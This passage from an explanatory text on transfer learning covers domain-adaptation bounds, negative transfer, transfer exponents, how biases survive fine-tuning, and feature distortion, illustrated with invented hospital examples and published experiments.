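Engineers can try to reduce a large distance with the discriminator method, which aims to make the two hospitals' representations indistinguishable. This method targets the first two terms of the bound but does not account for the third, λ. Johansson and colleagues prove that this can backfire. Restricting the final classifier to the representation leaves fewer models to choose from, so the distance cannot increase and λ cannot decrease.

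*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample that shows how far λ can rise. Each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct answer is "yes" above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct answer is "yes" below 1½. A model that answers "yes" between −½ and 1½ is always right in both domains, so λ is zero.

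Suppose the representation adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no discriminator could tell them apart. But the correct answer is "yes" above ½ for source cases and "yes" below ½ for target cases. For example, a source input of −0.2, which is a "yes", and a target input of 1.8, which is a "no", both become 0.8. Whatever the model answers at 0.8, it is wrong in exactly one domain, and the same is true at every other point. The two error rates must therefore add up to 100%, so a model with no errors in the source domain is wrong about every case in the target domain.

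The bound still holds here because λ has risen from 0 to 1, but engineers without target labels would see only a perfect source score and a perfect match between source and target. If the representation instead subtracted each target input from 2, the target would still be spread evenly between 0 and 1, but every "yes" would fall above ½ and the same model would be right everywhere. The engineers would see the same perfect score and match, and the training objective would rate both versions equally.

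The example shows that matched domains and a low source error do not guarantee that adaptation will help. It is contrived, however, and alignment often raises accuracy on benchmarks.

### When one domain has more positive cases

A more ordinary problem arises when the two domains have different shares of positive cases. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound for this situation, which applies to any method that feeds a shared representation to a shared classifier:

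$$\varepsilon^s + \varepsilon^t \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big(d_{JS}(Y_s,Y_t) - d_{JS}(Z_s,Z_t)\big)^2$$

Here *Y* is the correct answer, *Z* is the representation, and *d* with subscript JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The bound holds when the answers differ between domains at least as much as the representations do. If the representations match perfectly, the second distance is zero and the bound is half the square of the first.

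Suppose 10% of source patients and 50% of target patients have the disease. The squared distance is the entropy of the average rate, 30%, minus the average entropy of the two rates, where entropy measures how uncertain a yes-or-no answer is:

$$d_{JS}^2 = H(0.3) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[H(0.1) + H(0.5)\big] = 0.881 - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.469 + 1) = 0.147$$

Half of this is 0.073, so the two error rates must add up to at least 7.3%. This calculation uses base-2 logarithms because Zhao and colleagues, who don't name a base, give 1 as the largest possible divergence, which is correct only for base 2. Natural logarithms would give 5.1%.

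A step in their proof gives a much stronger result, by the same reasoning as in the Mount Sinai and NIH case. If the model must flag the same share *q* of patients in both domains, its source error is at least the gap between *q* and 10%, and its target error is at least the gap between *q* and 50%. These gaps add up to at least 40 percentage points for any *q*.

If the model makes no mistakes in the source domain, it flags exactly 10% of patients, so in the target domain it misses at least 40 of every 50 sick people. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is not always the tightest possible. In their counterexample, half of the cases are positive in each domain, so the formula gives zero, but the error rates in the two domains add up to 100%.

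They also ran the discriminator method on four transfers between collections of digit images that contained the digits in different proportions. Accuracy in the target domain rose quickly, within about ten rounds of training, and then gradually fell, even though accuracy in the source domain kept improving. The decline was more pronounced when they removed 70% of the images of digits 0 to 4 from the source. An engineer would need target labels to stop at the peak, because source accuracy alone would suggest training for longer.

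Engineers can partly remedy this if the hospital can estimate how common the disease is among its patients. They can then reweight the source data to match that estimate before aligning anything. In this example, each sick source patient would count five times and each healthy one about 0.56 times. Reweighting removes the conflict as long as the estimate is right. Zhao and colleagues recommend that methods align the answers as well as the representations.

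### Domains that do not overlap

Theory gives a stronger guarantee under covariate shift if the domains also overlap, meaning that every kind of input that can occur in the target domain has at least some minimum probability in the source domain. Reweighting the source data then produces an estimate of target error that approaches the true value as the data grow.

The estimate can be very noisy when few source patients resemble the target patients. If only 0.1% of source patients are over 70, compared with 60% of target patients, each older source patient has to count 600 times, and a few unusual patients could change the result.

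The guarantee does not hold without overlap. Johansson and colleagues give an example that can be adapted to hospitals. Suppose half of the patients at the source hospital have pneumonia, which shows up as a shadow on the X-ray. The hospital scans these patients on machine A and everyone else on machine B. At the target hospital, a shadow also means pneumonia and half of the patients have one, but they are the ones scanned on machine B.

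One model predicts from the shadow and another from the machine. Both classify every source patient correctly. Half of the patients at each hospital have a shadow and half use each machine, so each representation has the same distribution at both hospitals. At the target hospital, the shadow model is still always right, but the machine model is always wrong.

No amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data can distinguish the two models, because both fit all of it. People can choose correctly only because they know, from sources other than the data, that pneumonia causes shadows and that the choice of machine does not cause pneumonia.

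Matching the domains is also a poor substitute for overlap. Johansson and colleagues constructed one problem in which the source covers the whole target and another in which it covers only part of it. Maximum mean discrepancy, the distance measure used in the Sendai and Hirosaki study, was smaller in the second problem, where no method can be sure of succeeding. They propose a measure that detects only target inputs the source hardly covers, and it was 0 in the first problem and 0.33 in the second.

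Transfer can succeed without overlap, however. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) describes two domains whose inputs never coincide because one is a scaled-up copy of the other, as if two laboratories reported the same pair of blood values in different units. A model whose answer depends only on the ratio of the two values transfers perfectly. But engineers would again have to make an assumption about target answers they haven't seen, in this case that only the ratio matters.

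### Negative transfer

The theorems so far are about how wrong a model can be after adaptation. Whether the source data were worth using is a separate matter, and researchers long discussed it without an exact definition. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, supply one. For a training method *A*, source data *S* and target data *T*, negative transfer occurs when:

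$$\varepsilon^t\big(A(S,T)\big) > \varepsilon^t\big(A(\varnothing,T)\big)$$

The definition of negative transfer compares the same method with and without the source data. If the methods differed, a difference in results could come from the method rather than the source data. Comparing the best possible method in each case would not work either, because the best method with source data could always ignore them, so negative transfer would never occur. The definition also requires the same target data in both cases, which the NHS comparison did not have.

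Wang and colleagues identify three factors: how much the domains differ, which method engineers use, and how many labelled target cases they have. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, add poor data quality, since noisy source labels or a changing target domain can also hurt performance.

Experiments by Wang and colleagues show how these factors interact. They used the Office-31 benchmark, with pictures from Amazon listings as the source and pictures from a digital camera as the target. They tested both the original source data and a corrupted version, in which each picture had a 90% chance of being distorted and, independently, a 90% chance of getting a random label. They trained models using the discriminator method, with and without a filter that gives less weight to unhelpful source examples. The table gives target accuracy in percent.

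| Target training images with labels | Target data only | Clean source | Clean source, filtered | Corrupted source | Corrupted source, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3 | 76.2 | 76.0 | 12.9 | 13.2 |
| 10% | about 50 | 78.6 | 85.1 | 32.3 | 49.1 |
| 30% | about 79 | 80.2 | 89.0 | 51.3 | 80.6 |
| 50% | about 89 | 84.5 | 93.2 | 65.4 | 89.8 |

With no target labels, even badly corrupted source data helped, because the alternative was to guess among 31 categories. With labels for half of the target training images, even the clean source data did harm. Negative transfer therefore depends on how much labeled target data is available, and source data that helps a hospital with no labels can harm performance at a hospital with plenty.

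The wrong labels seem to have done more damage than the distorted pictures. In a separate test on two very similar domains, every source picture was distorted but correctly labeled, and the source data still improved accuracy by 6 to 8 percentage points. When the source was bad, performance tended to drop more for methods that matched the domains more aggressively, possibly because they were better at forcing unrelated examples together.

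The filter is the main practical remedy for negative transfer. It trains a discriminator to estimate the probability *D* that a picture and its label came from the target domain. It then weights each source example by *D*/(1 − *D*), so a pair that looks nothing like the target counts for very little. In the table, this nearly eliminates negative transfer once some target labels are available. But the discriminator needs those labels to learn how pictures and labels are paired in the target domain, and without any, the filter changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

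Zhang and colleagues list about fifty approaches, of which only six come with a proof that they avoid negative transfer. One of the six starts from a model trained on the labelled target data, then looks for the predictions with the largest worst-case gain over that model. Keeping the original predictions would give a gain of zero, so the worst case can't be a loss. The proof assumes that the correct answers are some weighted mixture of several source models' predictions, which might not be true in the mining town. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a team without target labels can't compute whether negative transfer has happened.

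### How much are target labels worth?

If target labels are so useful, a hospital might want to know how many it needs. Hanneke and Kpotufe answer this with a quantity they call the transfer exponent, written ρ. It describes how well success in the source domain carries over. Let *e* be a model's excess error, meaning how much worse it is than the best model in the set. Then ρ is a transfer exponent if, for some constant *C* and every model *h* in the set:

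$$C\, e^s(h) \ge e^t(h)^{\rho}$$

If *C* = 1 and ρ = 1, a model within 1 percentage point of the best in the source domain is also within 1 point of the best in the target domain. If ρ = 2 instead, the same model could be 10 points worse than the best in the target domain, since 0.1 squared is 0.01. To guarantee that it is within 1 point there, it would have to be within 0.01 points in the source domain.

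The exponent tends to be high when the source has few cases near the line between "yes" and "no". A model trained at a hospital that sees only very sick and very healthy people learns little about borderline patients, so it would make more mistakes at a clinic full of them. Moving a model from the clinic to the hospital could be much easier. The distance in the Ben-David bound is the same in both directions, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

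The bound can also be too pessimistic. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, target inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct answer changes at ½. Hanneke and Kpotufe calculate a distance of ¼ for this case, using a measure closely related to the one above. A bound based on that distance would allow for 25% error however much source data the engineers had. Yet a model that puts the cut-off at 0.6 is wrong for only 5% of source cases and 10% of target cases. Wherever a model puts the cut-off, its target error is at most twice its source error, so more source data can drive both towards zero.

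Their main theorem gives the best excess error that any method can guarantee. When answers are as noisy as the theorem allows in both domains, it is, up to constants and logarithms:

$$e^t \approx \min\left\{\left(\frac{V}{n_s}\right)^{1/(2\rho)},\ \left(\frac{V}{n_t}\right)^{1/2}\right\}$$

The two *n*s are the numbers of labelled source and target cases. *V* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of models is: the largest number of inputs that the models can label in every possible combination. Setting the two terms equal gives the number of target cases that the source sample is worth:

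$$n_t = V\left(\frac{n_s}{V}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

For example, suppose *V* is 100, ρ is 2, and there are a million labelled source cases. They are worth 100 × √10,000 = 10,000 target cases, because the theorem's source term, (100/1,000,000) to the power ¼, and its target term, (100/10,000) to the power ½, both equal 0.1. At this size, a target label is worth collecting if it costs less than 100 times as much as a source label. If ρ were 1, the source sample would be worth a million target cases, and if ρ were 4, it would be worth only 1,000.

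These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best. The theorem omits constants and describes the worst case, and modern networks have VC dimensions far above 100. The hospital also isn't given a value of ρ.

The hospital doesn't need one. Hanneke and Kpotufe give a procedure that finds all the models that do about as well on the labelled target cases as the best one, allowing for chance. From these, it picks the model with the fewest errors on the source data. Informative source data narrow the choice. If the source data are misleading, the chosen model still did well on the target cases, so the guarantee is what the target data alone would provide.

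This is probably the closest theory comes to guaranteeing that transfer is safe, though the hidden constant still allows mild negative transfer. The procedure also requires searching through every model that a deep network could represent, which is not feasible. Engineers would have to use an approximation, and the proof may not apply to it.

Training two models and keeping whichever does better on held-out target cases is simpler but can be imprecise. The error in the comparison shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases, so with 400 cases the hospital may miss a difference of several percentage points. A large source sample could have supported a choice based on smaller differences.

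### Choosing how flexible the model should be

The results above assume that engineers have already chosen a set of models. In practice they also choose the size of the network and other settings. *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning* (Hanneke, Kpotufe and Mahdaviyeh, 2023) proves that this choice is harder in transfer than in ordinary learning. The transfer exponent depends on the set of models, so a larger network may fit the source better and transfer worse, or the reverse.

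For example, a set of models with an exponent of 1 might be contained in a larger set with an exponent of 2. Suppose both sets have *V* close to 100 and include a model that is ideal for the target. With a million source cases and no target labels, the formula above gives an excess error of about 1% for the smaller set and 10% for the larger. Someone who knew the exponents would pick the smaller set.

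But if the best source model lies only in the larger set, in general no procedure can guarantee the better figure from the data alone. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the gap between the guarantees available to an informed and an uninformed engineer can be arbitrarily large. It closes only when there are enough labelled target cases to give a good guarantee by themselves. Ouali and colleagues' concern that engineers cannot choose between versions of a model without target labels therefore has a mathematical basis, and better tuning software would not remove the problem.

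### When two data sets are better than one

An odd consequence of Hanneke and Kpotufe's theorem is that, up to constants, the best guarantee is always the one the more informative data set would give on its own. This seems to conflict with the common experience that fine-tuning a pretrained model often beats both the original model and one trained from scratch.

Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli (2026), in *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning*, identify a setting in which using both data sets is provably better. They study linear models, which predict a number by adding up weighted inputs. Engineers first fit weights to the source data, with a penalty on large weights. They then fit the target data with a penalty on moving away from the source weights:

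$$\hat\beta_t = \arg\min_{\beta}\ \lVert X_t\beta - y_t\rVert^2 + \lambda_t \lVert \beta - \hat\beta_s\rVert^2$$

*X* and *y* are the target inputs and answers, and here λ sets how strongly fine-tuning keeps the model close to what it learned from the source. For certain combinations of sample sizes and input patterns, the fine-tuned model's error falls at a faster rate than any method could achieve with either data set alone. This can happen because some features vary more in one domain than in the other, so each data set can give precise estimates of weights that the other estimates poorly. With too few source cases, the best possible rate is the same as for target data alone, and with many, it is the same as for source data alone.

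In that favourable range, the best penalty for the first step depends only on the source data, so one well-trained source model could serve many targets. This is encouraging for anyone who pretrains a model without knowing who will use it.

However, the proof of faster learning requires the true weights to be identical in both domains. Only the inputs may differ, which excludes concept shift. Experiments with language models by Shabanzadeh and colleagues suggest similar effects beyond linear models, but the theorem does not cover such cases.

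### Guarantees about averages

All of these theorems concern average error in the target domain. A guarantee that a model is wrong for at most 5% of the district hospital's patients could still hold if 5% of the patients were children and the model was wrong about all of them. The definition of negative transfer also ignores such differences between groups, so source data could help adults, harm children and still count as a success. The theory does not rule out results like those at Hirosaki, where the local models had better overall accuracy but missed more high-grade growths.

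One could apply the bounds to each group or disease separately, but each would need its own labels, source error, distance and assumption about λ. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 labelled patients, of whom 200 are children. With *V* at 100, the target term in Hanneke and Kpotufe's formula is 10% for all patients together but about 71% for the children alone, which is too high to offer them any protection.

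## Which faults of the original model survive adaptation?

A fault in the original model is most likely to survive adaptation when nothing in the target data contradicts it. Adaptation is usually judged by accuracy, but a pretrained model may be far more accurate in its new setting than one trained from scratch and still carry its old bias, a problem called bias transfer.

Researchers used to disagree about how often a model's faults survive adaptation. *Pretrained AI Models* (Varshney, Keskar and Socher, 2019) treated the biases of a large pretrained model as fixed, because changing such a model takes so much computing power. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) notes that others found it just as plausible that target data would overwrite the model's existing biases. Experiments support each view under some conditions.

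### Why training can leave a bias in place

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain the mechanism with a linear classifier, which uses a function σ to turn the weighted total of an input's features, *w·x*, into a probability. A bias is a direction *v* in the space of inputs to which the classifier is very sensitive, so that *w·v* is far from zero. For a target example with the correct answer *y* (1 for yes, 0 for no), the gradient of the usual loss is:

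$$\nabla \ell_w(x,y) = \big(\sigma(w \cdot x) - y\big)\,x$$

Each training step subtracts a small multiple of this gradient from the weights. The part in brackets is a single number, so the step can only move the weights along *x*, forwards or backwards. After any number of steps, the total change to the weights is a weighted sum of the target inputs. If *v* is at right angles to all of them, training does not change *w·v*.

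Suppose the university hospital puts a metal marker on X-rays from its intensive care ward, where most patients have pneumonia. The first feature is 1 if the image shows a shadow and −1 if it doesn't. The second is 1 if there is a marker and 0 if there isn't. The source model gives these features weights of 2 and 3. The district hospital doesn't use markers, so the second feature is always 0 in its data.

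A healthy district patient without a shadow has the input (−1, 0). The total is −2, which σ turns into a 12% chance of pneumonia. The correct answer is 0, so the gradient is 0.12 × (−1, 0) = (−0.12, 0), and a step of size 1 changes the weights to 2.12 and 3. The second weight never changes because the second entry of every gradient is zero.

If training settles at weights of 2.5 and 3, the model gives this patient an 8% chance, which is an improvement. But if the district hospital later opens an intensive care ward and adopts the same markers, a healthy patient with a marker and no shadow will get a total of 0.5, or a 62% chance of pneumonia. The marker still multiplies the odds by about 20, as it did before adaptation, and no test on the hospital's earlier images could have revealed this fault.

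Real images have many features, and training on 200 labelled X-rays with 1,000 features each leaves at least 800 independent directions in the model's weights unchanged. If the target data included markers equally often on X-rays of sick and healthy patients, training would reduce the weight on the marker.

The argument is exact only for a linear model that starts from the source weights. Engineers often add a penalty that shrinks every weight, which would slowly reduce the bias. In a deep network, full fine-tuning can change the features, so the bias may disappear or change. With linear probing, engineers usually replace the last layer, so only a bias in the fixed features can survive.

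### From yellow squares to chain-link fences

Salman and colleagues then tested deep networks, starting with an artificial bias. They added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet without changing the labels, so the square became a clue for "dog" (attackers use a similar technique to hide triggers in models). They trained ResNet-18, a small image network, on the altered pictures and adapted it to various other tasks whose training images had no squares. They measured how often adding a square to a correctly classified test image made the model misclassify it.

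With linear probing, the square caused more errors across the target tasks than it did in models adapted from a clean source. Full fine-tuning reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. In a test of full fine-tuning on only one target task, the square affected other network designs less than it affected ResNet-18, so the main results may overstate the problem for those designs.

The bias transferred even when only a small share of the source images had squares. Adding squares to more images made the source model more sensitive to them but had no clear effect on the adapted model. An engineer therefore couldn't tell how much bias would remain after adaptation just by measuring it in the source model.

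The researchers also balanced the target data by distributing squares evenly across its categories, so that a square no longer predicted the category. This removed the bias under full fine-tuning but not completely under linear probing.

The next experiment used a more natural clue. The source data showed dogs with people and cats without them. The target data had 485 cats and 485 dogs, with no people in any picture. After both linear probing and full fine-tuning, the model was still highly sensitive to people. The experiment did not test balanced data, in which people would appear with both animals.

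The third experiment by Salman and colleagues did test balanced data. They trained a model to classify 10,000 celebrity photographs as "young" or "old". Men made up 80% of the old faces and 20% of the young ones, so the model learned to associate men with being old. They then adapted it to three sets of 10,000 new faces in which gender did not predict age. One set contained only women, one was 20% men and one was half men. Compared with a model from a source without the bias, the adapted model remained biased on all three sets, under both linear probing and full fine-tuning. This differs from the yellow-square bias, which balanced data and full fine-tuning had removed.

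Finally, the researchers looked for biases that ImageNet already contained. A chain-like pattern made ImageNet models more likely to predict "chain-link fence", and a yellow circle made them more likely to predict "tennis ball". The researchers adapted one of these models to CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, none of which is fences or tennis balls. When they laid either pattern over the test pictures, the adapted model's predictions shifted heavily towards particular categories, after both linear probing and full fine-tuning. This did not happen with models trained only on CIFAR-10. The researchers did not try balancing the target data here.

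CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so the problem was not a shortage of data. Presumably few of the pictures contain anything like a fence, and adding more pictures of the same kind would have left the bias in place, as in the linear example. But the patterns were artificial overlays, so we can't infer from the experiment how often an ordinary photograph would trigger the same mistakes.

### When target data can correct a bias

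Wang and Russakovsky reached a more optimistic conclusion. They fine-tuned every layer of a ResNet-50 in all their experiments. In the first, they compared a model pretrained to tell men from women with three control models pretrained to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They fine-tuned each model on 1,024 celebrity photographs to recognise one of 11 other attributes, then compared how often the model wrongly reported that attribute in women and in men. The gender model ended up no more biased than the controls for seven attributes, but more biased for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes.

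The bias was more likely to transfer when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the target data, when gender was easier to see than the attribute, and when there were few target images. The starting model stopped mattering at about 512 target images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. The estimates for correlation and visibility come from only 22 observations, so their direction is more reliable than their size.

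They then tried to correct the bias by changing the target data. In one test, women made up 20% of the faces with bags under the eyes in both the training and test data. The researchers raised that share in the training data, either by substituting new images or by reweighting existing ones, and left the test data alone. The table shows the results for MoCo, a general-purpose image model. The gap is the false-alarm rate for women minus the rate for men, in percentage points.

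| Women's share of training faces with bags under the eyes | AUROC, new images | Gap, new images | AUROC, reweighted | Gap, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −46 | 0.892 | −45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −27 | 0.886 | −34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −5 | 0.86 | −17 |

Going from 20% to 30% removed about two fifths of the gap with no visible drop in AUROC. Going to 40% nearly closed the gap but lowered AUROC by 0.03. Reweighting reduced the gap less, but it required no new photographs.

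However, not all of this gap came from the pretrained model. Nobody had planted a gender bias in MoCo, and any model would learn to associate bags under the eyes with men if most of the faces that had them in the target data were men's. The experiment shows that engineers can reduce the total bias, which is what matters to the people affected, but it is weaker evidence that they can remove a strong bias inherited from the pretrained model.

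### Why the two studies disagree

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that their conclusion differs from that of Salman and colleagues because the earlier study froze layers of the network. This fits the yellow-square experiment, where balanced data removed the bias once every layer could change. But it doesn't explain the face experiment, where the bias survived full fine-tuning on 10,000 balanced images.

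Overlap between the visible signs of different attributes may explain the face results better. Wang and Russakovsky tested only attributes that look the same in men and women, so they excluded "young", but Salman and colleagues used age. The signs of age and gender overlap in a face, so a model may struggle to ignore one and still use the other, while a yellow square is easy to separate from everything else. The studies also set different standards, because Salman and colleagues counted any extra sensitivity compared with a clean source model, while Wang and Russakovsky asked whether the gap became small.

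Freezing layers does not always make bias worse. *SWiFT* (2025), which proposes a method for removing bias from trained models, reports that retraining only the last layer generally gave higher AUROC and less bias than several forms of full fine-tuning. In some cases it gave poor AUROC, probably because the fixed features mixed useful clues with biased ones. Wang and Russakovsky cite earlier work in which retraining the last layer on about 130,000 celebrity photographs reduced a model's reliance on a false clue. With enough balanced data and well-separated features, retraining the last layer can remove the influence of the biased features.

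A more basic limitation is that engineers have to know about a bias to correct it. Wang and Russakovsky had gender labels and knew which gap they wanted to close. A district hospital that has never used metal markers would have no reason to collect images with them.

Fine-tuning on more target data can also introduce new biases. In *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*, Ranjit, Ray and colleagues (2023) measured how closely six models associated pictures of objects such as cars and surfboards with pictures of men and women. Models trained on labelled pictures tended to keep more of their old associations than models trained without labels, and fine-tuning on larger target sets was more likely to create new ones. The study measured associations in the models' internal representations, which may or may not affect their decisions.

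Engineers also cannot reliably predict a model's bias after adaptation from its bias before. *From Global to Local* (2025) examines CLIP models, which link pictures with text. A pretrained model that did better on pictures of lighter-skinned people did not necessarily answer questions about those pictures more accurately after adaptation.

### Removing bias before transfer

If removing a bias from the original model reliably kept it out of adapted versions, the many teams that adapt the model would not each have to remove it. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) tested this with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. Hate-speech detectors often flag harmless sentences that mention groups such as Muslims. The researchers first trained a detector with a penalty for relying on the names of such groups, then fine-tuned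 it on new data without the penalty.

The table shows results for posts from two websites, Gab and Stormfront. The score adds up the differences between each group's false-alarm rate and the overall rate, so lower is better.

| Method | Gab to new Gab posts | Stormfront to Gab | Gab to Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target data only, no penalty | 21.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Transfer, no penalty | 17.7 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
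| Transfer, penalty before transfer | 10.0 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Target data only, with penalty | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

When the new posts came from the same website, the benefit of the earlier penalty clearly carried over. When they came from a different website, most of the improvement came from the extra training, and the gain from the earlier penalty was no larger than the variation between runs. Applying the penalty directly to the target task worked much better in every case. In another test, a model moved from classifying occupations to working out whom a pronoun refers to. The transfer increased gender bias, and earlier mitigation reversed only part of the increase.

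Freezing the corrected layers to protect them lowered the score from 12.2 to 7.8 when the detector moved from Stormfront to Gab, but raised it from 6.9 to 8.2 in the other direction. In both cases, the detector also became worse at finding hate speech.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found even less benefit from early mitigation. They removed gender associations from RoBERTa's representations of words, then fine-tuned it to identify people's occupations from online biographies. The removal worked, but the fine-tuned model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she".

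The bias seems to have come mostly from the biographies. A version of the model with no pretraining had almost the same pattern of bias across occupations, with a correlation of 0.93. Equalising the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation hardly changed the pretrained model's bias, although balanced target data had nearly solved the problem for bags under the eyes. Balancing the numbers does not change how people write about male and female surgeons, so the wording can still carry the bias.

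The two studies are compatible, as Steed and colleagues suggest. Jin and colleagues taught the model a related task in a less biased way, and this training is closer to the final use than editing the model's representations of words.

### Newer language models

More recent work gives some support to correcting the base model. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that weight changes that reduced bias in the base versions of Llama and Mistral also reduced it in the versions trained to follow instructions. The paper concludes that developers could correct a base model once and leave the models derived from it "essentially unbiased". That goes well beyond the evidence, because following instructions is a general skill, whereas Steed and colleagues found that training on data for a specific task can bring the bias back.

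Many teams now adapt a model just by writing a prompt. This leaves every weight unchanged, so bias should survive it, and *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) found that it usually does. The correlation between a model's bias before and after prompting was at least 0.94 for gender in a pronoun task, and at least 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion in question answering. The researchers tried several prompts meant to reduce bias, but none worked consistently across models, tasks and groups.

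Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, traced biases through the training of Olmo 3, a language model whose developer has published each stage. They asked for 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as a random butterfly or a random number, and then put each question in 30 everyday settings. After its first round of instruction training, the model chose the monarch butterfly every time when asked directly and in 93% of the settings. It chose 42 as a random number 73% of the time when asked directly, but in only 13% of the settings. Vo and colleagues call a preference deep if it persists across settings and shallow if it mostly disappears.

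Deep biases affected 9.8% of the questions after pretraining and 12.6% after all later training. Shallow biases, which depend on the wording of the question, rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. After the first round of instruction training, 62% of the deepest biases matched the pretrained model's top answer, compared with 21% of the shallowest. Strong preferences from pretraining therefore often survived later training.

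Vo and colleagues also conclude that deep biases are harder to remove than shallow ones. Further fine-tuning on varied answers cut deep biases by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3. But deep biases were initially rarer, and both kinds fell by a similar proportion, about 41% to 42%. Rewriting the model's standing instructions cut deep biases by about 15% and shallow ones by about 23%. The results therefore support the conclusion for prompting but not for retraining.

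A preference for monarch butterflies harms nobody, and a bias against a group of people might behave differently. But if it behaved like a deep bias, a job applicant could not escape it by getting the recruiter to reword the question.

### One base model, many products

Many products now start from the same few base models, so a fault that survives adaptation can affect the same person in several products. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) describes the concern that an applicant could be shut out of a whole job or credit market if every employer or lender used the same algorithm.

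*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) defines outcome homogenisation as the extent to which the same individuals or groups get bad results from every decision-maker. In the paper's experiments, sharing training data reliably increased it, and the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups. A company could therefore compare average results for men and women and overlook individuals who get bad results everywhere. The results for sharing a base model were mixed and depended significantly on the method of adaptation, so a shared base doesn't necessarily lead to shared failures.

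Newer language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base design, and between more accurate models. Some of this may be due to the questions, since any good model may choose a wrong answer that is nearly right. But if accurate models tend to fail on the same cases, choosing a different supplier may offer less protection than it seems to.

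Shared errors could still be worth accepting if the shared model makes fewer errors overall. Suppose three employers screen the same 1,000 qualified applicants, each using a different model that wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the errors are independent, there are 300 wrongful rejections, but only about one applicant is rejected by all three employers. If the employers instead adapt the same, better base model, and all three versions wrongly reject the same 4% of applicants, wrongful rejections fall to 120, but 40 applicants are rejected by all three.

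*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) disputes that a single shared algorithm raises the risk of such systemic exclusion. The paper also points out that people's control over their own results is a consideration both for and against a single algorithm, which could make it harder to work for a better result but easier to game the system. In the invented example, whether the shared model increases exclusion depends on how similar the three original models' errors were. If those models already rejected mostly the same people, the better shared model would reduce exclusion as well as total errors. No employer could tell from its own records, which would show only that its error rate had fallen from 10% to 4%.

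## What happens to cases that the target data leave out?

Fine-tuning can make a model much worse at cases that the target data leave out, even cases that the original model handled well. Engineers may not notice, because they usually test the adapted model on data with the same gaps.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain one way that fine-tuning can make a model worse on inputs the target data leave out. Engineers who adapt a model to a new task usually replace its last layer with one whose weights are random or zero. The new layer makes large errors at first, and full fine-tuning reduces them by changing all the layers at once. This changes the features that the earlier layers compute, and it changes them more for inputs like the target data than for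 other inputs. The last layer is fitted to the changed features, so it works less well on inputs whose features changed less.

A small invented example follows their equations. A pretrained model adds up the amount of shadow in the lower lung, *x₁*, and in the upper lung, *x₂*. The last layer multiplies the total by *v* to estimate how severe the disease is:

$$f(x) = v\,(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$$

Both *b*s start at 1, *v* starts at 0, and the true severity is twice the total shadow. The district hospital's training images have shadows only in the lower lung, so *x₂* is always 0.

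Linear probing keeps both *b*s at 1 and raises *v* to 2, which is correct for both parts of the lung. Full fine-tuning raises *v* and *b₁* together, because raising either reduces the error. It does not change *b₂*, for the same reason that training never changed the weight on the metal marker. With very small training steps, *b₁*² − *v*² stays at 1, so training ends with *b₁* at about 1.6 and *v* at about 1.25.

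Their product is 2, so the model estimates severity correctly for every shadow in the lower lung. But it multiplies shadows in the upper lung by 1.25 instead of 2, which underestimates their severity by more than a third. Stopping the training early would make this worse, because *v* rises towards 1.25 during training and never exceeds it.

Kumar and colleagues prove a more general version for linear networks. If the pretrained features are perfect, linear probing makes no errors outside the target data, while fine-tuning from a random last layer makes errors there throughout training. The proof requires that the target data lack some directions present in the other inputs.

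Their remedy is to do linear probing first and then fine-tune the whole network. In the example, probing sets *v* to 2, which reduces the error on the target data to zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing. Real features are never perfect, and the researchers could not prove that the remedy works with imperfect features, so they tested it.

They adapted image models to six datasets, then tested them on new images of the same kind and on ten sets of images that differed from the training data. Each table cell gives the percent accuracy on the same kind of image, then on the different kind.

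| Training images → different images | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | Probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches → photographs, clip art and paintings | 84.5 / 55.5 | 89.4 / 79.7 | 91.6 / 80.7 |
| Satellite images of North America → Africa and Europe | 56.5 / 32.0 | 49.1 / 36.6 | 51.8 / 36.8 |
| Some species of bear and other animals → other species of them | 97.1 / 77.8 | 96.5 / 82.2 | 97.8 / 82.6 |
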